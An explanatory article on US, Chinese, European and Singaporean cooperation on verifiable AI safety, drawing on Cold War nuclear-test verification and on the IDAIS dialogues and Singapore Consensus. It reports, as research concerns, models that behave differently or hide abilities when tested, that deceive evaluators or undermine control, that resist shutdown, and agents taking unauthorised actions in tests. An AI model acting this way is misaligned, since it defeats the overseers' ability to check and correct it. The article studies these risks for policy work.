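# Scientific collaboration between American, Chinese, European and Singaporean researchers on verifiable AI safety

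## What is verifiable AI safety, and why would rival countries work on it together?

Verifiable AI safety is the effort to support claims about the safety of artificial intelligence with evidence that outsiders can check. A claim might be about a system, such as that a chatbot will refuse to help design a weapon, or about the people in charge of it, such as that a company has kept within a limit on training. In August 2026, Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposed in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that rival countries develop such evidence together. Dong wants scientists in China and the United States, along with researchers in Europe, Singapore and elsewhere, to treat verifiable safety as "a collective scientific endeavor". They would decide which capabilities need testing, what evidence a developer should produce before deployment, and how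 independent examiners can work without seeing trade secrets or model weights.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it, which is one reason most leading American companies keep theirs secret. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Dong's proposal mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It relies heavily on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

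### Why not wait for trust?

Dong is suspicious of American AI companies because, she says, they judge their own models largely by standards that American institutions wrote, and then choose who gets access. Anthropic, for example, first offered its Mythos model only to selected institutions. She accepts that frontier models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks, but objects that talk of these risks also protects particular firms and makes export controls seem respectable. Export controls are laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or people. She also grants that Americans have little reason to be reassured by an open safety pledge, however sincere, that no outsider has verified.

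The following month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that asked for both slower frontier development and continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering", according to the Associated Press, in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Days earlier, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. China called the accusation "groundless", as The Straits Times reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Chinese officials have some grounds for doubting the motive behind Amodei's call for a slowdown, since he also asked for chip limits, and the alleged distillation gives American officials some grounds for doubting China's motives.

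Dong thinks substantive cooperation should come before trust. She points out that Cold War negotiators worked without trust, using seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections so that neither government had to rely on the other's good intentions. The usual advice, however, is to repair relations first. George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that substance "will come only after mutual trust is built".

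The incentives support her on this point. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares states that cannot check on each other to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. US Vice President JD Vance described the same problem in an interview that AI Frontiers quoted in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, partly because China might carry on.

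A decent chance of catching a cheat changes that calculation more than goodwill does. Wagman (2026) argues this in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, drawing on her experience chairing Israel's authority against money laundering. She writes that perfect verification is impossible, and that the realistic aim is to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance becomes the rational choice. In her view, the two governments need to agree only on the catastrophes that neither wants, not on privacy, censorship or military use.

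A toy calculation shows how likely detection must be to deter cheating. Suppose a state gains *g* if it cheats unnoticed and loses *c* if the other side catches it. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds *g*/(*g* + *c*). This threshold is 50% when the gain equals the penalty and 90% when the gain is nine times the penalty. Imperfect checks can therefore sustain a bargain over modest advantages. They are less likely to work if a government believes that a short lead in AI would bring lasting dominance, because *g* then far exceeds any plausible penalty. *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, similarly cautions that a country that expects its lead to be decisive has no incentive to join a monitoring scheme at all.

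Finally, Dong argues that scientists can build the tools for checking while trust is still scarce. She lists tests of a model's most troubling capabilities before release, tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and mathematical proofs about some of the code that models write. She also points to cryptography, which, according to an article in Lawfare, allows one party to run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another party that the result is genuine, while revealing only the result.

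Countries can support this research while remaining rivals. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the US government to speed up verification technology for "mutually distrustful parties" and also recommend extending the American lead over China.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejects the comparison with the Cold War. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press. If he is right about today's tools, countries have reason to hesitate before signing a treaty, but little reason to stop working on better tools unless nobody can build them. Experts disagree widely about whether anyone can. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) collected expert estimates for hardware that rival states could use to check each other. The optimists expected production at scale after two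 years and tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought it impossible.

Dong herself calls it naive to think that verification can take the politics out of technology. Countries will still dispute where test data comes from and where to place red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that parties agree an AI system must never have or show. In 2025 she had already argued, in *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What is the greatest risk of artificial intelligence?"), that a single global framework for AI risk was neither achievable nor necessary. Her 2026 proposal is more modest and calls for common methods of measurement. Even these methods will not be entirely free of political dispute, because choosing to test for cyberattack skills involves deciding that they matter more than, say, political persuasion.

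Dong also concedes that models are opaque, that developers update them quickly, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and specialists in both countries worry about it. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a guidance document, names models that deceive their evaluators as a risk. Dong concludes that a one-off certificate is worthless for such models and that checks must be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

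### Two meanings of verification

Dong's article uses "verification" for two different activities. One is system verification, which means showing that an AI system meets its specification, the definition of how it should behave. Dong means this when she asks for tests of a model before release. The other, which she means when she invokes arms control, is compliance verification, or showing that a company or state keeps a commitment.

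More than 100 contributors helped to shape *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the leading scientific statement on the subject. It defines verification as providing justifications or guarantees "that a system meets its specification", and sums this up as "did I build the system right?" It distinguishes this from validation, which checks whether the specification itself meets the needs of users and society. An engineer could verify that a chatbot refuses every request on a list of forbidden topics, but the chatbot would still fail validation if the list omitted an important topic.

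The methods Casper and Mindermann group under verification all examine the system. In red-teaming, people or programs attack a model to provoke harmful behaviour. Other researchers try to prove mathematical limits on what a system will do, or to work out what happens inside it. Casper and Mindermann write that mathematical techniques cannot yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. In the same document they discuss hardware that could help countries check each other's commitments, which is verification in the second sense and falls outside their definition.

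Harack and colleagues define the second sense as any process that lets member states assess each other's compliance with an agreement. Much of this work concerns compute, meaning the chips and the calculations they perform to train or run a model, because chips are physical objects and fill large buildings.

An agreement between states may well need both. For example, two governments might promise to allow the wide release of a frontier model only after tests show that it gives novices no serious help with cyberattacks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) break verification into four checks, which would apply to this treaty as follows.

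| Check | Kind of verification | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The test results are correct | System | A dangerous model passes |
| The declared model really produced the declared outputs | Compliance | A company submits a tame model for testing and runs a different one |
| The owners account for all use of known data centres | Compliance | An undeclared model trains in a declared building |
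| Nobody has hidden data centres or large hidden collections of chips | Compliance | An undeclared model trains somewhere else |

Even an excellent test is useless if it is run on the wrong model, as is a complete inventory of data centres if nobody has examined the model they run. Baker and colleagues warn that even when all four checks succeed, and inspectors can confirm that a model scored below an agreed number on an agreed test, somebody still has to show that the number is related to the danger that worried the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, takes up the same problem and examines how to turn broad governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check.

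### What it takes to check one claim

Dong puts writing attack code first among the capabilities examiners should test. An example of a claim about this capability is "this model cannot help a novice write attack code".

Nobody can test that sentence until someone decides who counts as a novice, how much time the novice has, which software the code must break into and which tools the model may use. The examiners also need a comparison group of novices who work without the model, since a person who could have found the code through a search engine has gained little from the model. Such studies, which measure how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities, are called uplift studies.

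If the developer only promises that the claim is true, customers and governments can hold the company to that promise, but they have no evidence about the model. Even a sincere developer may be wrong. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers find many properties of their own frontier models difficult to verify.

A developer's own report is more useful because it can set out the tests, the scores and the version of the model, which lets outside experts criticise the method. California's Senate Bill 53 is built around such disclosure. As GovAI explains in *Trust but Verify* (2026), companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. That power matters because the developer chose the tests and decided what to publish, so a reader who has only the report cannot tell whether less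 favourable results were left out.

A replicable outside test removes much of this dependence. The examiners publish their procedure, and a second team, preferably in another country, runs it on the same model to see whether the result holds. If 300 novices each make one independent attempt with the model's help and none produces working attack code, the true success rate is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A sceptic in Beijing or Washington can accept that figure without having to trust the developer.

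The figure is still far from justifying "cannot". If a million similar people tried, a success rate of 1 percent would mean 10,000 working attacks. The result also applies only to one version of the model in one configuration, and a more skilled questioner might get further than the 300 did. Casper and Mindermann report that experts and automated attacks consistently extract harmful behaviour from frontier systems, and that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

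Evaluation awareness is a more serious problem. If the model recognises the experiment and holds back, the 1 percent figure describes only how it behaves when tested. Recruiting 3,000 novices would make the estimate ten times as precise but would not solve this problem.

Open-weight models need an even harsher test. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so examiners have to do the same before they measure anything. A defensible version of the original claim would specify the model version, the tools, the people and the margin of error. For some models, even that version would be impossible to defend. According to Casper and Mindermann, some developers say that their own evaluations no longer rule out a high level of cyber risk.

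### What each place brings

American companies have most of the closed frontier models. US developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by the Slovenian newspaper Delo in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How the superpowers would tame artificial intelligence"). These companies control access to the weights and internal test records, so without their cooperation an outside scientist can examine little more than the public product.

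Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba release strong open-weight models. Scientists in any country can download the same weights and repeat each other's experiments without asking permission, which makes these models convenient for joint research but also hard to safeguard. The models also weaken one argument for leaving China out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that international cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through export controls and very strong security around model weights. But Casper and Mindermann put open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. A lead that short leaves little time, and no government can recall weights once a developer has published them.

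Europe is strongest in regulation and testing. The European Union's AI Act requires risk assessment of certain models, and the EU's AI Office had a contributor at the Singapore exchange. Britain, outside the EU, runs one of the best-funded AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies, under various names, that test advanced AI and research its safety). Delo puts the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at almost $90 million a year, against $15 million for its American counterpart, CAISI. In August 2026 the British institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled tests. Dong opens her article with this case, in which a public body in one country found faults in the products of another country's companies.

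Singapore acts as host. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority helped bring together the contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus in May of that year. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The exchange partly resembled an unofficial, or Track 2, dialogue, in which scientists or former officials meet without speaking for their governments. Some of the contributors did work for governments, but they took part as individuals and could not make commitments for anyone else.

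## What did Cold War scientists achieve by building verification methods together?

From 1958, American and Soviet scientists worked on how one country could detect another's underground nuclear explosions from far away and measure their size. Their governments distrusted each other for most of that time, but in 1990 they ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of nuclear tests. They did so after scientists from both countries had tried out the measuring methods side by side.

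Dong is therefore right that arms control began before the two sides trusted each other. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that each country usually assumes the other would cheat if it were sure it wouldn't be caught. But progress came much faster after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, which makes it harder to say how much credit the scientists deserve.

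### From Geneva to the Group of Scientific Experts

In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed that about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect explosions of roughly five kilotons or more. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons.) This consensus soon broke down. American underground tests that autumn produced weaker signals than expected, and the American physicist Albert Latter and his colleagues then calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity.

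*The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) also describes Latter's response to a Soviet claim in 1960. Soviet negotiators reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive had produced the same seismic signal as a five-kiloton nuclear test would in Nevada. Latter refused to accept this because the Russians "have not given any confirmatory details". The claim makes sense today, since rock in much of the former Soviet Union carries seismic waves far better than the rock under Nevada. But few details of the blast emerged until the 1990s, so nobody else could check the claim and it did little to help the Soviet negotiators.

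Scientists from both blocs continued to discuss verification privately at the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings that began in 1957 in a Canadian village of that name. In 1962 American and Soviet participants suggested that each country accept sealed, automatic seismic stations on its soil. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three. The governments still could not agree on how many inspectors should visit suspicious sites, and in 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were hardest to check.

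The Group of Scientific Experts worked more slowly and more officially. The disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in 1976, and governments appointed its members. They designed an international system for exchanging seismic data and ran large trials of it in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. When governments agreed in 1996 to ban all nuclear tests, they based much of the ban's monitoring network on the group's work. The network operates, but the ban has never entered into force because some of the governments that must ratify it have not done so.

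### How a 150-kiloton test could look like 440

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists now had to detect explosions and also estimate their yield, the energy they released.

They did so by measuring the height of a particular wave on a seismogram and correcting it for distance, which gives a magnitude, *m*. Magnitude rises with the logarithm of the yield, *Y*, in kilotons:

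*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀(*Y*)

The constant *b* sets how quickly magnitude grows with yield, while *a* depends heavily on the rock beneath the test site. The US government kept its constants secret. Khalturin and colleagues give an *a* of 4.45 and a *b* of 0.75 for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, from research that other seismologists published in 1992. They give 3.92 and 0.81 for hard, wet rock at the American site in Nevada. With these figures, a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 6.08 in Kazakhstan and 5.68 in Nevada, a difference of 0.40.

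The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the difference to geology. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of waves passing through it. The rock under Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, and absorbs much less. Seismologists confirmed this by comparing two kinds of wave from the same explosions: surface waves, which largely bypass the hot zone, and the waves normally used to estimate yield, which travel down through it. From this comparison, they estimated the difference between the sites at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units.

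American analysts had built their formula from US and French tests and calibrated it for Nevada. If analysts apply it to Soviet tests without correction, a site difference of 0.35 multiplies every estimate by 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. Even a correction that is slightly too small leaves the estimates noticeably too high.

| Shortfall in the correction (magnitude units) | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton test |
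|---|---|
| 0 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.1 | about 200 kilotons |
| 0.2 | about 280 kilotons |
| 0.35 (no correction at all) | about 440 kilotons |

The early American formulas were based on the assumption that explosions in granite followed the same simple relationship everywhere, so they had no correction for the site. Seismologists later realised that each test site needed its own. The US government then subtracted a correction from the magnitudes of Soviet tests, and raised that correction several times on the advice of panels of seismologists. By the 1980s the argument was over whether the correction was large enough. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Thomas Cochran, a scientist at an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, blamed the accusation on a wrong correction. He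 was a party to the dispute, but the Office of Technology Assessment also found the Soviet record consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. With a low correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests seemed to exceed the limit, but so did about as many American tests when measured the same way.

That is what one would expect if both countries tested up to the limit. Measurements scatter, so about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will look slightly bigger. Analysts can reduce this random error by combining methods. The agency calculated that three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, are together accurate to within a factor of 1.5. But averaging cannot remove an error about the rock in Kazakhstan, which pushes every estimate the same way, so someone had to take measurements there.

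The treaty's protocol provided for this by requiring each country to hand over geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions from each distinct testing area. But the protocol would take effect only on ratification, and the Senate was holding back partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. Many experts also doubted the value of the promised data, because the treaty gave neither country a way to confirm the yields the other reported.

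### Measuring each other's bombs

The first step came from a private group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, which agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986 to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. Gorbachev had suspended Soviet testing the year before and wanted the United States to do the same. By July, American scientists had instruments running near Semipalatinsk, the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated that the first year would cost the group about $2.4 million.

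The American half of the exchange went less smoothly. The Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites around the Nevada test area only if they also watched a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred measuring system, and the Soviet side declined.

In September 1987 the joint team in Kazakhstan set off three chemical explosions of 9 to 20 tons. Because the scientists knew the size of each charge, they could study how well the local rock carried seismic waves. One station clearly recorded a blast of about ten tons from 255 kilometres away. The following year a US government programme took over the American side of the work.

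On 30 May 1988 the American and Soviet foreign ministers signed an agreement on a larger project, the Joint Verification Experiment, according to *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Each country would set off one nuclear explosion at its own test site while a team from the other measured it on site. The Nevada test took place on 17 August and the Semipalatinsk test on 14 September.

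To measure a bomb's yield with CORRTEX, engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb, and the shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave and, with data on the surrounding rock, the yield. This estimate does not depend on how seismic waves travel across a continent, so analysts can use it to calibrate seismic estimates. For example, if the cable shows a yield of 120 kilotons, distant stations record a magnitude of 6.0, and *b* is 0.75, then *a* for that site must be about 4.44. Analysts can then use this value for every other explosion in the same kind of rock, including ones from years before.

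The Office of Technology Assessment noted that this made the accusation of cheating less plausible. A Soviet government that had secretly broken the limit would hardly have invited Americans to calibrate its test site, because the result would have exposed its old tests as well as any new ones.

Each side also gave the other data on five large past explosions, the first such data the Soviet Union had ever provided, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets End Test-Verification Talks; Broad Progress Cited*. Both governments ratified the treaty in 1990, with a new protocol that allowed seismic as well as on-site measurement. Cochran (1990) wrote to the Senate that July, in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, that the improved seismic method had an uncertainty of about 15 percent. He added that running the whole seismic network in the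 Soviet Union for a year cost a fraction of what a single on-site measurement did.

He also complained that the US government was keeping the results of the joint experiment secret, although the Soviet government did not object to their release. The secrecy kept the best calibration data from independent seismologists, who had done much to correct the original error, while officials in both governments could use it.

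### Showing an answer without showing the bomb

A seismometer far from a test site reveals little about how a weapon works. Inspecting an actual warhead is harder, because the radiation it gives off can reveal its contents and some of its design.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the two looked identical from outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Experts therefore developed equipment that measured the neutrons coming from a missile. The neutron pattern was enough to tell the two missiles apart without opening either, and a neutron count reveals much less about a warhead than a detailed analysis of its radiation would.

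An information barrier hides even the measurement from inspectors. The two sides first agree on a question, such as whether a container holds more than a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium. A sealed instrument takes the reading, a computer inside compares it with the agreed threshold, and a light shows the inspectors only "yes" or "no".

If either side builds the inspection instrument alone, the other will be suspicious. The host worries that it leaks secrets, and the inspectors worry that someone has rigged it to give a positive result. One remedy is for the two sides to build several identical copies together, choose one at random for the inspection, and let the inspectors take another apart. They can also test the instrument on objects whose contents both sides know. American and Russian specialists developed prototypes with the International Atomic Energy Agency between 1996 and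 2002, but their governments never put them into routine use. Some proposals for testing an AI model without seeing its weights use the same idea.

### The exchanges that ended

The Joint Verification Experiment led to further contact. Scientists from the American weapons laboratories visited the closed Soviet cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk in 1990 and 1991, and the laboratory directors exchanged visits in February 1992, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Science Collaboration*. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, later said that the experiment's main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists in person, rather than any procedure.

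American laboratories tried something similar with China in the mid-1990s, working with Chinese scientists on export controls, the protection of nuclear materials and ways to verify a test ban. In 1998 the two sides demonstrated a system in Beijing for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a declassified report alleging that China had stolen design information on American nuclear warheads. The committee treated scientific contact as one channel for espionage. China denied the charges, and several American scholars criticised the report's evidence and reasoning, but the exchanges still ended.

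This failure bears more directly on present-day cooperation with China than the Soviet success does. The joint work did not require either side to share warhead designs, but that did not protect it once Congress began to see the contact itself as a danger. American and Soviet scientists had more political protection in 1988 because their leaders had signed a treaty they could not ratify without agreed measurements. No pending treaty between the United States and China depended on the results of the laboratory exchanges, so politicians could end them with few consequences for themselves.

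### Did the scientists cause the agreements?

Two Russian historians of the 1986 project, Amramina and Pilipenko, think scientists achieved what politicians could not, and credit the project, along with the finding that the accusations of cheating were mistaken, with reviving stalled talks. Some evidence from Washington also supports this view. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests, and the Natural Resources Defense Council attributed the vote to what its stations seemed to show about Soviet attitudes to inspection. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the measure before it became law.

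Accounts differ on who first thought of the joint experiment. Siegfried Hecker, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at the time, told the Nuclear Museum that several people claim the idea, and that one story traces it to a joint committee of the American and Soviet science academies. A White House statement credited "a U.S. initiative" (Reagan Library, 1988).

Cochran suspected that the administration had insisted on its elaborate on-site method to hold off pressure for a complete test ban. He quoted Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who had written in 1988 that time spent on irrelevant monitoring techniques would make it easier to "stave off" such a ban. Governments can thus use verification research to delay an agreement as well as to reach one.

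In July 1989 Cochran and Evgeny Velikhov, the Soviet physicist who was his partner in the seismic project, ran another experiment to show that inspectors could check for nuclear-armed cruise missiles at sea. They set out to confirm the presence of a nuclear weapon on a Soviet warship in the Black Sea. But the United States had a large advantage in these missiles, and the Reagan administration had already made clear that it opposed monitoring them, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments*. The 1991 arms reduction treaty contained no verified limit on them.

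The same two men had led both projects. The seismic project contributed to an agreement that both governments had come to want, while the naval project met an American refusal. These outcomes suggest that the scientists did not create the political will for arms control. They did remove one argument against it, and they had tested methods ready when leaders changed their minds. Without those methods, the Senate could have kept refusing a treaty that the Soviet Union was probably obeying all along.

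### What carries over to AI

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent and describes verification as a promising subject for rivals to study together. The precedent is more relevant to checking chips and data centres than to checking a model for dangerous behaviour, which is much harder to measure.

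Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards, and that AI has nothing comparable. In the seismic dispute, Washington and Moscow argued about the correction for one site, but they agreed on what a kiloton was, and seismologists in either country could read the same magnitude from the same wave. AI examiners can agree that a model solved 60 percent of a set of hacking problems, but they have no accepted formula for converting that score into an amount of danger, so they have no equivalent of *a* to correct.

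Calibration is difficult for the same reason. The closest equivalent to a bomb of known yield would be a model in which a joint team had planted a flaw. Examiners in each country could then check whether their tests found it. This would be worth doing, but tests that find planted flaws might still miss flaws that arise on their own.

A country could try to evade detection by muffling a nuclear test in an underground cavity, which might shrink the seismic signal by a factor of 70 at low frequencies. But the Office of Technology Assessment judged that nobody could secretly dig a cavity large and strong enough to hide a test above ten kilotons. Negotiators therefore had an upper bound on the size of test a country could hide, and could choose a treaty limit above it. Nobody has established a similar bound on how much ability an AI model can conceal when it detects that it is being tested.

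The rock under Semipalatinsk also did not change between 1978 and 1988, so one good calibration measurement could correct ten years of estimates. An AI developer, however, can update a model in weeks, and examiners would then need to repeat at least some of their work. The developer is also usually a private company, whereas the Cold War governments owned the bombs they agreed to measure.

Despite these differences, one piece of Cold War advice should still apply. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that negotiators begin with a limit they could already monitor well, build a network designed to monitor a stricter one, and tighten the limit as they learned what the network could do. AI scientists could likewise begin with a few capabilities that examiners in both countries already measure with similar results, and leave harder claims until their tests of those also give similar results.

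## What have scientists' meetings agreed since 2023?

At meetings since 2023, researchers from China, the United States, Europe and Singapore have agreed that AI systems should not have certain abilities, that developers should have to show that their systems respect those limits, and that much of the science needed to show this does not exist yet. These agreements are less exact than those reached by the experts who met in Geneva in 1958, who agreed on how many monitoring stations they needed and how small a nuclear explosion the stations would detect.

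Scientists have reached agreements mainly in two series of meetings. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together a few dozen scientists and former officials, who issue a short statement at the end of each meeting. The International Scientific Exchanges on AI Safety in Singapore draw more than 100 people and produce a long research agenda, the Singapore Consensus. Some of these scientists also work on the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence for governments.

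### From joint research to verifiable red lines

Four scientists convened the first dialogue on 31 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. They were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. About 20 people signed the dialogue's statement, four from Chinese institutions and most of the others from North America or Britain. According to IDAIS, the signatories called for countries to coordinate their safety research and governance to prevent uncontrolled frontier AI development from putting humanity at unacceptable risk.

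The group met again in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. This time about half of the 25 signatories came from China. They included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu; and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic signed.

The Beijing signatories proposed red lines prohibiting AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, as well as systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The next day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. In its account, IDAIS does not name the officials or mention anything they did afterwards.

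A ban of this kind needs a test for whether someone has broken it. Two years later, Casper and Mindermann reported that attackers had used an Anthropic model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025, and that a later Anthropic model had considerably stronger cyber skills. They also cited experiments on whether models can replicate themselves or resist shutdown, but cautioned that these measure separate skills and do not show that current systems could escape human control. People could disagree about whether this evidence showed that developers had already crossed one or two of the Beijing lines, and the scientists had no agreed measurement to settle the question.

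At the third dialogue, held in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, the scientists turned to the question of proof. The Safe AI Forum hosted the dialogue with the Berggruen Institute. Founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, the Forum is a nonprofit that supports the whole series and takes no money from companies that develop AI. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, publishes a record of the dialogues on its website. Its founder, Adam Gleave, signed the first three statements.

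More than 30 people signed a statement in Venice, about a dozen of them from Chinese institutions. The signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Zhipu's chief scientist Tang Jie, former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs a European committee on AI standards. They described AI safety as a "global public good" and asked states to cooperate on it even while competing elsewhere.

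The Venice signatories proposed a "safety assurance framework" under which a developer would have to demonstrate to the authorities in its own country that its systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which reprinted the statement, describes how countries could enforce global standards by making access to their markets depend on compliance. A company that wanted customers abroad would then have a reason to comply even if its own government was lax.

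AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024) also calls for independent research into verification, so that safety claims can be trusted whether a developer or a state makes them. The research would therefore have to cover both system verification and compliance verification. The statement proposes international bodies to prepare for AI emergencies as well.

The Safe AI Forum held the fourth dialogue in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. Participants included Yao, Russell, Fu Ying and Geoffrey Hinton, the Canadian computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. They discussed deception by AI systems and warned in their statement that some systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

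This warning is a problem for the Venice framework, because a developer deceived by its own system could give the authorities a sincere but mistaken demonstration of safety. The Shanghai group therefore asked governments to require tests before deployment and monitoring after it. It called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. It also called for research into systems that are safe by design, so that less depends on catching misbehaviour later. The scientists then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. As of July 2026, FAR.AI's record listed no further dialogue.

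### Why the larger meetings took place in Singapore

Singaporean officials took part in the dialogues before hosting meetings of their own. Kwok-Yan Lam, who runs Singapore's AI safety institute, signed the Beijing and Venice statements. Ong Chen Hui, of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, signed the Venice statement.

In December 2024, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a closed workshop in Singapore for more than 20 specialists from over six countries. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants could not be quoted by name. The workshop's summary describes Chinese, Western and other perceptions of AI risk as "fundamentally compatible", with institutions in different regions emphasising different dangers. It also warns that formal testing standards might be premature. The participants preferred to let different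 methods develop first, while researchers from several countries built sets of tests that anyone could use.

*Strengthening global AI Safety*, by officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes the country's position. Singapore chairs the AI working group of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which also deals with the United States, Japan, India and South Korea. It has organised a challenge in which experts from Southeast Asia, China, India, Japan and South Korea attacked AI models to see how they handled the region's languages and values. These are Singapore's own claims, but they fit the simplest explanation for its role as host, which is that it has working relations with both the United States and China and no leading frontier developer to protect.

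The first exchange took place on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A committee of eight prepared a draft, drawing on research agendas from bodies such as Britain's AI safety institute, OpenAI and the US standards agency, NIST. Its members included Bengio, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance. The committee sent the draft to every participant and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) published the result as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

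The contributors in 2025 included employees of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Chinese contributors came mostly from universities and research institutes, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Dong Ting was one of the contributors from Tsinghua University.

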